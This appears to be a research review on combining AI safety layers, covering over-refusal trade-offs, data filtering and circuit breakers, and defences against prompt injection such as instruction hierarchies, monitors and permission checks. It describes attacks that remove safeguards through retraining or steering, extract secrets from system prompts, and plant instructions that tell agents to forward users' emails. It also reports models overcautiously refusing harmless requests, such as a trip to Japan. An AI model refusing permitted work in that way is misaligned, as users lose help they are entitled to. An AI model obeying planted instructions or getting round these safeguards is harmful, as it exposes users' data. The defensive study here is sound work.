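Long and colleagues tested 13 single measures and 15 combinations on LLaVA-1.5, an old open model that reads both images and text. Safety prompts and safety training mostly produced a safety shift, meaning the model refused more requests whether or not they were harmful. Rewriting the request, for example by having the model state the user's intention first, mostly helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding random noise to the text or image had little effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language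 Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites similar evidence from text-only models, where self-reminders, example refusals and voting over altered copies of the prompt all stopped more attacks but also rejected more harmless prompts.

The model then answers. In one benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, the harmful words appear only in the image. The other, MOSSBench, includes harmless requests that look suspicious. The table gives results for the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters.

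| Measures | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety prompt | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Example refusals and answers | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Altered decoding | 8% | 97% | 31% | 94% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
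| Safety prompt, safety training | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Examples, safety training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Examples, altered decoding | 38% | 96% | 55% | 87% |
| Intention, safety prompt | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Intention, safety training | 28% | 97% | 43% | 78% |

The safety prompt and safety training both make the model more likely to refuse, and their effects at least add up on harmful requests but interfere on harmless ones. On MM-SafetyBench, the corrected independence prediction is that the model doesn't refuse 0.88 × 0.80 / 0.94 = 0.75 of harmful requests, which means it refuses 25%, but with both measures it refused 56%. On MOSSBench it refused 61% of harmful requests, almost exactly as predicted, but answered only 72% of harmless ones, compared with a prediction of 87%.

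A threshold would explain both results. If the model refuses once its tendency to refuse passes a certain level, two small increases in that tendency can together make it refuse many requests that neither increase would have made it refuse alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack may have refused so many harmless requests for the same reason.

Long and colleagues conclude that pairing a safety-shift measure with a discrimination measure gives a better balance. Their refusal probabilities support this, but the model's actual answers support it only weakly. Stating the intention and adding a safety prompt worked well together on MM-SafetyBench, where the model refused 36% of harmful requests and still answered 97% of harmless ones. But combining two safety-shift measures, example refusals and altered decoding, did about as well on both MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench. On MOSSBench, adding the intention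 step to safety training cut the share of harmless requests answered from 88% to 78%. The share of harmful requests refused also fell, from 50% to 43%, though this could be chance, since there were only 196 harmful requests. On the larger model, example refusals alone did slightly better on MOSSBench than the intention step and safety prompt together.

One mixed pair made the smaller model answer far fewer harmless requests on MM-SafetyBench. The model answered 95% of them when a caption replaced the image, 96% with the safety prompt alone, and 25% with both. The safety prompt tells the model to examine the image carefully before doing anything else, so removing the image may have made that instruction impossible to follow.

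The mismatch between refusal probabilities and answers isn't surprising, because the two measures of success against harmful requests had a rank correlation of only 0.59 across the methods. The model also refused more often when asked to judge a request than when asked to answer it. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", so even a useless answer to a harmless request counted as helpful if it contained no such phrase.

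The effect of safety training also depends heavily on the training examples. When Long and colleagues used a dataset that emphasises rejecting requests, the model refused every harmful request on MM-SafetyBench but answered only 9% of the harmless ones. After they mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered 43% of the harmless requests and still refused 97% of the harmful ones. A developer therefore can't assume that two models with refusal training will respond the same way to a second safety measure.

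### Combining data filtering with circuit breakers

*Data filtering* removes documents about a dangerous subject before *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. The aim is to keep the model from learning dangerous information. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, those containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology. They also applied circuit breakers, sometimes with latent adversarial training, to both kinds of model. They then tested each model on questions about biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons.

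| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breakers alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on texts about the subject | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resist | Resist |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Resists partly | Resist better | Resist best |
| Disturbing the activations | Resists partly | Resist partly | Resist best |
| Retraining, then supplying a passage | Fails | Fail | Fail |

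The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with only the post-training measures. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it had no effect on filtering. However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it like any other model. Circuit breakers prevented this because they disrupt the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from.

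Combining filtering with circuit breakers worked better than either alone against attacks with solved examples and disturbed activations. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability from filtering, and the combined models did about as well as the others on ordinary tests. The two methods complement each other, much like the gibberish and fluent-English filters in the earlier example, because each is strong where the other is weak.

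That example assumed an attacker who chooses one type of attack, but here the attacker can use two in sequence. Retraining removes the circuit breakers, and the passage then supplies the knowledge that filtering left out, so the combined attack succeeded against every model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the practical harm may be limited, because someone who already has the passage could read it themselves.

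Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist retraining. Different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to further training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model without changing its outputs, then retrained it briefly. It reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 58.5% with its original weights and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They also made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one without removing any data. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

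The results on new questions are less clear-cut. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the altered filtered model 54.0% and the original filtered model 45.3%. The change removed about three-fifths of filtering's advantage, although averages over three runs are too noisy to estimate the fraction precisely. The runs lasted 293 steps, so they are weak evidence about the much longer attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

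### Does filtering make refusal training harder?

O'Brien and colleagues' models had no refusal training, so their experiments can't show how filtering affects such training. A developer might reasonably worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't recognise.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on differently filtered text, then trained each one to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The outcome depended on how they had filtered:

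- When they had replaced only the medical tokens with a blank marker, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.
- When they had left the medical tokens visible but never trained the model to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- When they had removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

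Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. This makes control coarse. Probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might not be able to make the model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. Rathi and Radford also didn't test the refusals against jailbreaks, so a higher refusal rate on plain questions may not mean better protection.

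Filtering out harmful content in general has worked less well than filtering out one field of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text from the pretraining data sometimes interfered with safety training, making the models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of what the filter is meant to remove. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, but a model can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost anywhere in its data, and it may need some bad examples to recognise what it should refuse.

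One of the two studies, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), therefore did much more than filter. It rewrote harmful web pages as lessons about the harm, added refusal dialogues and moral education, and marked harmful passages with a tag. While the model writes, a modified decoding method steers it away from text that would probably be tagged. The full package cut attack success on a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also made the model refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the model turned down a request about a trip to Japan because a Shakespearean style would be inappropriate, and wouldn't help with a nappy advertisement because it involved products for children.

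*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared intermediate versions of this model after editing their activations to suppress refusals. The version with every ingredient kept the most refusals, which suggests that the ingredients support one another. Agnihotri and colleagues also call refusal-only training the most fragile approach, but every version they list with refusal dialogues also had filtered and rewritten text. Each version was tested on only 50 harmful prompts, so small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

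### Does the order of the changes matter?

Developers usually change a model several times before releasing it. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) covers 417 combinations of three kinds of change, mostly applied to Llama 3 8B. *Knowledge editing* replaces individual facts, *unlearning* tries to remove knowledge of a subject, and *compression* reduces the computing resources a model needs by rounding its weights or setting some to zero.

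To judge a pair of changes, A and B, they applied them in both orders and measured how well A had worked on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case their two measures are

order-free error = 1 − the better of the two scores

order sensitivity = the difference between the two scores

They add up the results over a range of settings, such as increasingly severe compression. A low order-free error means at least one order works, and a low order sensitivity means the choice of order makes little difference.

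In one pairing of editing and unlearning, the edits worked perfectly in one order and failed completely in the other (an order-free error of 0 and an order sensitivity of 1). The unlearning method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and tends to damage everything else, so presumably the edits worked only when they were made after the unlearning. RMU, a more selective method, scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject while preserving them elsewhere. With RMU, the order changed the success of edits by at most 0.01.

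Compression often weakened the other changes. With the rounding method GPTQ, edits made by fine-tuning scored 0.79 in the better order and 0.43 in the worse one, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 with another rounding method, AWQ. Compression also weakened unlearning. With one pair of methods, the model correctly answered 28% of questions about dangerous knowledge in the better order and 50% in the other (guessing would get 25%). Unlearning before compression generally worked best, but the best order for editing depended on the methods.

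Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression changes how a model stores knowledge, which makes targeted changes harder. Another possible reason is that an edit makes small adjustments to the weights, which rounding can erase. A test of general ability may miss the damage. For one pair of interventions, the order in which they were applied changed the edit score by 0.24 but made no difference to the score on a standard test of general knowledge. Because developers compress most of the models they deploy, a safeguard that works in the full model needs testing again in the compressed one. Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't include refusal training, so their results don't show how well it survives compression.

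Later research has mostly looked at the side effects of single changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates the search for side effects of editing, unlearning and *distillation*, but covers them one at a time. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested combinations in *DETER*, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then added either RMU after pretraining or suppression during it. For suppression, they followed every fiftieth training step with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

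Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text an attacker had to retrain the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives this as a multiple of the amount needed with filtering alone.

| Parameters | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 13.5 |
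| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 20.4 |

Before retraining, the two largest RMU models had shown less medical knowledge than the suppressed ones, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have preferred the weaker safeguard. Even with a twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi's results show that suppression and RMU each add something to filtering, but they didn't test either one without filtering, so the results don't show whether the effects add up.

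### Do internal measures fail differently from refusal training?

Developers who add circuit breakers to refusal training hope that the circuit breakers will still work if a prompt bypasses the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* supports part of this, because it found that circuit breakers worked on models with no refusal training.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested circuit breakers on two models with 100 fixed prompts that contained strings found by automated search. One model stayed safe on 65 of them and the other on 74. Those totals don't show whether circuit breakers and refusal training fail on the same prompts.

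When an attacker can retrain the model, the two measures share a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that ordinary retraining undid circuit breakers, and they cite earlier work in which it also undid other safety training. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reports that one kind of tampering removed much of the safety of vision-language models, regardless of how their developers had aligned them, and that latent adversarial training didn't prevent this. *Fool's Gold* (2026) lists circuit breakers among the measures that protect a model's refusals but don't control what it reveals once those refusals are gone.

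Changes to refusals can also spread further than intended. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests about one subject also changed their refusals on others. For example, unlearning refusals about safety affected those about cybersecurity and bias. This would be expected if refusals on different subjects rely on some of the same weights, and it makes it less plausible that two measures that both adjust those weights would fail independently.

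Data filtering is more likely to fail in different ways from the other measures, because it limits what the model knows instead of how it behaves. The passage attack defeated filtering but not circuit breakers, while retraining defeated circuit breakers but not filtering. Rosati and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much of filtering's resistance to retraining comes from the missing knowledge, but they don't change the finding about the passage attack.

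Shared weakness to retraining matters less when users can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface, since most attackers can then only send prompts. No controlled comparison seems to exist for that case. Such a comparison would test the model with refusal training, with circuit breakers, with both and with neither, using attacks adapted to each version and a set of harmless requests. *Deep Ignorance* tested every combination only for filtering and circuit breakers. The claim that refusal training and circuit breakers cover each other's failures is still a reasonable guess.

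## Does layering protect agents against instructions hidden in what they read?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker was the model's user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, such as whoever planted the line on the cleaning-product manufacturer's page telling AI assistants to forward the user's emails. Refusal training helps little here, because forwarding emails is an ordinary request and is harmful in this case only because it didn't come from the user.

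Developers use several layers of defense against hidden instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's as hardened system prompts, a way of marking untrusted text, detectors, and FIDES, which controls where information may flow. The first three should keep hidden instructions from taking effect, and FIDES should prevent the harmful action even if the model follows them.

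### How a model learns to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces training on such a hierarchy to a three-level scheme that researchers tried on GPT-3.5 in 2024. OpenAI now uses four levels, with the application's developer ranked between the system prompt and the user.

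Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any answers, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer asks for answers in French and the user asks for a table, the model should write a table in French. If the user asks for English, no answer can satisfy both instructions, so the model should keep answering in French.

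To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, each with a short program that checks whether an answer obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. A second language model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model in training fail, tests it on that model, and revises it. The model in training then answers several times, and the answers that pass the check are rewarded. The attacking model's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

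A model can score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without those tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Long and colleagues found the same difference between refusing more and telling requests apart in other internal measures. Similarly, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* reports that marking every token with its source mainly changed how readily the model refused, and did less for its accuracy in resolving conflicts.

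The training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. Its ordinary answers got a little worse, beating an older model's in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

### What the ranking leaves to the model's judgement

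To apply the ranking, the model needs the source of each piece of text, which the software around it supplies as labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model give more weight to text with a privileged label, so if the software mislabels a web page as privileged, the training increases the page's influence.

Even with correct labels, the model has to decide what counts as a conflict. Taken literally, the rule above would let the agent follow the planted instruction on the manufacturer's page, because the user never said not to forward the emails, and the agent can forward them and still answer the question about bleach. The model has to infer that the user wouldn't want the emails forwarded, or that it shouldn't take instructions from a web page.

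Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in what it reads. They may ask it to open a file and follow the setup steps, without saying which steps would go too far. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed couldn't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads, because those defences let the agent take direction only from the user's prompt.

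Models also misapply the ranking when instructions plainly conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent tests in which commercial models gave too much weight to a lower-ranking request. Test scores may not carry over to agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test of tool use gave models ready-made tool calls and results, so the models never chose a tool.

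A company that rents a model usually can't apply hierarchy training to it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) therefore leaves this training out of its stack and relies on layers around the model.

### Adding layers to a hardened model

Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, the trained version, and the trained version with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the trained model, which read the conversation and judged whether the answer had broken the hierarchy. The testers earned bonuses for success and could refine their attacks.

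| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% |
| With hierarchy training and monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the training. The monitor probably helped too, but if it made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The testers also made fewer attempts against it. Nobody tested the monitor with the untrained model, so we can't calculate what the combined effect would be if the two layers worked independently. The testers typed their messages directly, whereas a prompt injection reaches the model through something it reads.

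OpenAI also tested five additions against fixed attacks, including the monitor, a second model that rewrites answers, and the *sandwich* method, which repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. Rewriting and the sandwich method made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, the gains in robustness were smaller and the losses in ability were larger. Some additions reduced both robustness and ability, which counts as interference under the definitions used here. A hardened model has fewer failures for an added layer to correct, but the layer can still spoil correct answers.

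The monitor was more useful against an attacker that learns. When OpenAI trained a language model to attack the hardened system, the attacker's success rate rose more slowly with the monitor than without it.

#### Google's test of training and a warning

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a stack of defences on a task closer to an agent's real work. A user asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise a calendar event that an attacker has shared. The attack succeeds if the agent copies the user's passport number into the event, where the attacker can read it. The best automated attack succeeded every time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences.

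Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On 1,799 prompts designed to defeat Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when Shi and colleagues adapted the attack to the new model, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task and 53.6% in a similar email task. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

They then added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The warning alone had reduced attack success on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and combining it with Gemini 2.5 brought the rate to 6.2%. This is below the corrected independence prediction of 10.2% (0.946 × 0.108 / 1.00), so the two layers add up and may reinforce each other.

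This is slightly surprising, because Google had used the same warning to produce safe responses for the training, so the two layers might be expected to overlap. One possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 follows warnings better than Gemini 2.0 does. Shi and colleagues tested the warning alone only on Gemini 2.0, so the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the training. Each figure also depends on the best attack found in a single search.

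Nearly all the protection in the calendar task came from the warning, but it would also discourage legitimate sharing, such as giving an airline a passport number when the user wants the agent to. Shi and colleagues say that the warning probably suits this simple test too well and may do worse against more complicated attacks.

They also tried several injection detectors, with middling results. One uses a separate model to compare the retrieved text with the agent's response and look for signs that the agent obeyed the text. Another receives only the user's request and the response, and checks whether the response makes sense. Because the untrusted text is hidden from this detector, an attacker can't address the detector directly, but it may block a sensible action whose reason appears only in that text.

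#### Warnings on weaker models

The same kinds of layer did not help in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The study tested nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on banking tasks, using four kinds of fixed attack, and tried six defences one at a time. On Qwen-3-14B, the most resistant model, attacks took over the agent in 81.9% of 576 cases with no added defence and in 83.0% to 88.7% with one.

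The smallest increases could be chance, but the largest, from markers that separate untrusted text from instructions, is less likely to be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such additions distract the model. A warning in the prompt left the rate at 86.3%. The wording and tasks differ from Google's, but the contrast suggests that a layer made of text depends heavily on how well the model follows it. Stacking several of these layers on a weak model may therefore achieve little.

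A probe that read the model's activations as the agent took in the planted text did much better, detecting 97% of the hijacked runs on Qwen-3-14B while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. It detected only 53% when it read the activations later, as the agent called a tool. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the same collection of attacks, so the probes may do worse on new ones.

### How well do current agents resist?

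Anthropic's results show that added safeguards made single attacks on agents much less likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The benefit can shrink when attackers keep trying. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports that attackers' success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a cut of about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

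The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate falls to about zero when the company combines the model's training, probes that look for injections, and Auto Mode, an automatic check on its coding agent's actions. Cherny gives no figure for each layer alone, so we can't tell whether their effects add up or one layer accounts for most of the reduction.

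Hidden instructions remain harder to resist than direct ones. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the instruction hierarchy, but 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside content.

Most of these results come from tests that the developers ran or paid for. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Auto Mode and recorded no successful attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, without telling the model to do anything harmful.

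### A filter that knows the secret

An output filter can be very reliable when it knows exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, into Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. An attacking model then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts per round and building on what had worked.

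They scored each leak from 0 to 1. Each secret in the answer added 0.30, the assistant's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt added 0.05. The table shows when each layer first leaked badly, meaning a score of at least 0.9.

| Layers in place | First serious leak | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of incoming prompts | Round 39 | 0.9 or more |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 | 0.9 or more |
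| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 | 0.9 or more |
| Statement that the system prompt has priority | Round 247 | 0.9 or more |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 | 0.95 |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds | 0.10 |
| Output filter, alone or with all of these | None in 500 rounds | 0 |

The combined layers without the filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. A score of 0.10 is too low to include any of the secrets, so the leaks were only the assistant's name or scraps of the instructions. Deep and colleagues emphasise the leaks, but by their own figures stacking worked well, since every layer alone had leaked secrets within 277 rounds. But this was a single run, and the individual layers tended to hold for a long time and then fail all at once. The "hierarchy" in this stack was also only a statement in the prompt, with no extra training to support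 it.

With the output filter in place, the scoring program recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that compares the answer with the system prompt, so instructions in the text cannot override it. However, the scoring program looked for the same strings as the filter, so both would have missed a secret that the model encoded or described indirectly. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

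Their case for keeping secrets out of prompts doesn't depend on the filter. With their usual safety settings on but no added layers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300.

Harmful actions are much harder to filter than known secrets. The login token should never appear in any answer, so the filter needs only a short list of strings and no understanding of the conversation. But forwarding an email may be what the user wants or what an attacker wants, and the two commands can look identical. A filter could stop an agent from emailing a stored password, but it has no list of every message the user would object to sending.

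### Checking permissions outside the model

A *permission check* intercepts each action an agent proposes and allows it only if it satisfies a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how programmers protected databases from users who typed commands into search boxes. Fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text did more to protect databases than trying to recognise malicious text.

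Some of these systems check only the action. Progent, for example, checks the name of the tool and the details the agent passes to it. Others also track where information came from. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and uses the labels to decide which actions the data may influence. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds they considered succeeded.

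Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three simulated workplaces. They used a standard fixed attack and then an adaptive one aimed at the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. The table gives averages over three runs, with task completion measured under the fixed attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no check | Fixed attack, with Progent | Adaptive attack, with Progent | User's tasks completed, without and with Progent |
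|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

The banking result is the most encouraging, because attacks fell by nine-tenths and the agent completed just as many tasks. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent did less. In the email and calendar setting, there were no attacks to stop, but the check still halved the work completed. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

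The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction to get it past the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. They work for a company that builds such defences, but they acknowledge that one weak attack on one weak model proves little.

### Do rules and models fail for different reasons?

The argument for combining a trained model with outside rules is that they have different weaknesses. The wording of an injection can get a model to follow it, but a fixed rule doesn't interpret the text, so better wording doesn't help the injection get past the rule. An attacker therefore has to get the model to take a harmful action that the rules allow. Yang's results partly support this, since hand-written rules and AI judges mostly missed different dangerous actions.

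The argument fails for attacks that need only permitted actions. Wang and colleagues tested Progent and several other defences with GPT-4o-mini on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. Progent blocked nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a forbidden tool. It gave little protection against attacks that changed a detail, such as the account number for a payment the user had asked for, or that led the agent to a wrong conclusion about what to do. Progent could check that the agent was allowed to make a payment, but not that it had picked the right account for the right reason. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed to below 30%, even without an attack.

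Suppose a hardened model obeys 5% of planted instructions, and the rules block every action outside the user's task. If 90% of the attacks in a benchmark need a blocked action, and the model resists both kinds of attack equally well, the stack lets through 0.5% of the benchmark's attacks. An attacker who uses only permitted actions would still succeed 5% of the time, so the benchmark would make the stack look ten times safer than it is against that attacker.

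The rules can also be vulnerable to the same attack as the model. If a language model updates them after reading a web page, as in Progent's standard set-up, the page can influence both the agent and the check. Systems that track where text came from avoid this only if they correctly label which text to trust. Most trust everything the user types, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system treats any instructions in it as the user's own. Checks on actions also don't stop an agent from giving its user a false summary.

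Rules enforced outside the model are a good second layer wherever a developer can list in advance the actions a task needs. A read-only assistant that answers questions about cleaning products doesn't need to send email, and a rule against sending it would block the email even if the model obeyed a planted instruction to send one. Such rules are harder to write for a request like "read this email and add any meeting to my calendar", where a stranger's text is supposed to trigger an action. Some systems then ask the user to approve each step. Narisetty and colleagues point out that users tire of approving steps and that attackers can try to deceive them too.

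## Can one safety intervention weaken another?

A layer that alters a model's answers can weaken the model's own refusals, while a rule that software enforces outside the model, such as a ban on sending email, leaves them unchanged. The voting layer that may have made Llama-2 easier to attack is one possible example of weakening. The evidence is better for steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes.

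Developers can steer a model towards refusal as a safety layer, but they can also steer it for convenience, for instance to make it less hesitant or its formatting more consistent. Any harm this does to refusals shows how easily a change made for another purpose can disturb refusal training, though it isn't a case of two safety layers interfering.

### Steering for compliance or format

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For compliance steering, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then found the direction in the activations that best separated the two. For format steering, they compared the activations for questions with and without a request to answer in JSON, a standard data format, and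 steered along the average difference. They used no harmful requests to find either direction.

Both kinds of steering worked as intended. Compliance steering cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised its share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

The steered models also gave more harmful answers. Xiong and colleagues sent each model 400 undisguised harmful requests. JSON steering raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, and compliance steering raised it on Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%. They then used an adaptive attack that could query the steered model but couldn't see or change the steering. On Llama-2, it succeeded for 77% of requests without steering, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Steering also seemed to help two other attacks, but those tests covered only 50 requests. One attack's success rate doubled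 from 10% to 20%, which is only five more successes and could be chance.

The size of the measured effect depends on which classifier counts the refusals. On harmful requests from another benchmark, compliance steering cut Llama-3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to another. JSON steering lowered the rate by only two or three points with either classifier, so format steering doesn't greatly reduce refusals in every model.

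### Why would a push towards JSON affect refusals?

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. The first measures its tendency to refuse and the second its tendency to write JSON. The model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2. In vector terms, the refusal direction is w = (1, 0), and the model refuses when w·h > 2, where h is the activation vector. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the refusal score becomes

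w·h + α(w·v)

The second term is the side effect, which is zero only if the steering vector v is at right angles to the refusal direction. The table gives the refusal scores for three requests under different steering vectors, with α = 1.

| Request | No steering | v = (−0.5, 2) | v = (0, 2) | v = (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, undisguised | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Harmful, disguised | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
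| Harmless but suspicious-sounding | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

All three vectors push equally hard towards JSON. The first also points slightly away from refusal, which is enough to make the model answer the disguised harmful request. The model still refuses the undisguised version, so a tester who tried only undisguised requests would see no harm. With α = 3, the model would answer the undisguised version too. The last vector points slightly towards refusal and makes the model refuse the harmless request.

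In a real model, this shift seems to matter most at the start of the response, because a model that has begun to answer tends to continue. Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each successive token and found the largest differences in the first few, where a model normally begins either a refusal or an answer.

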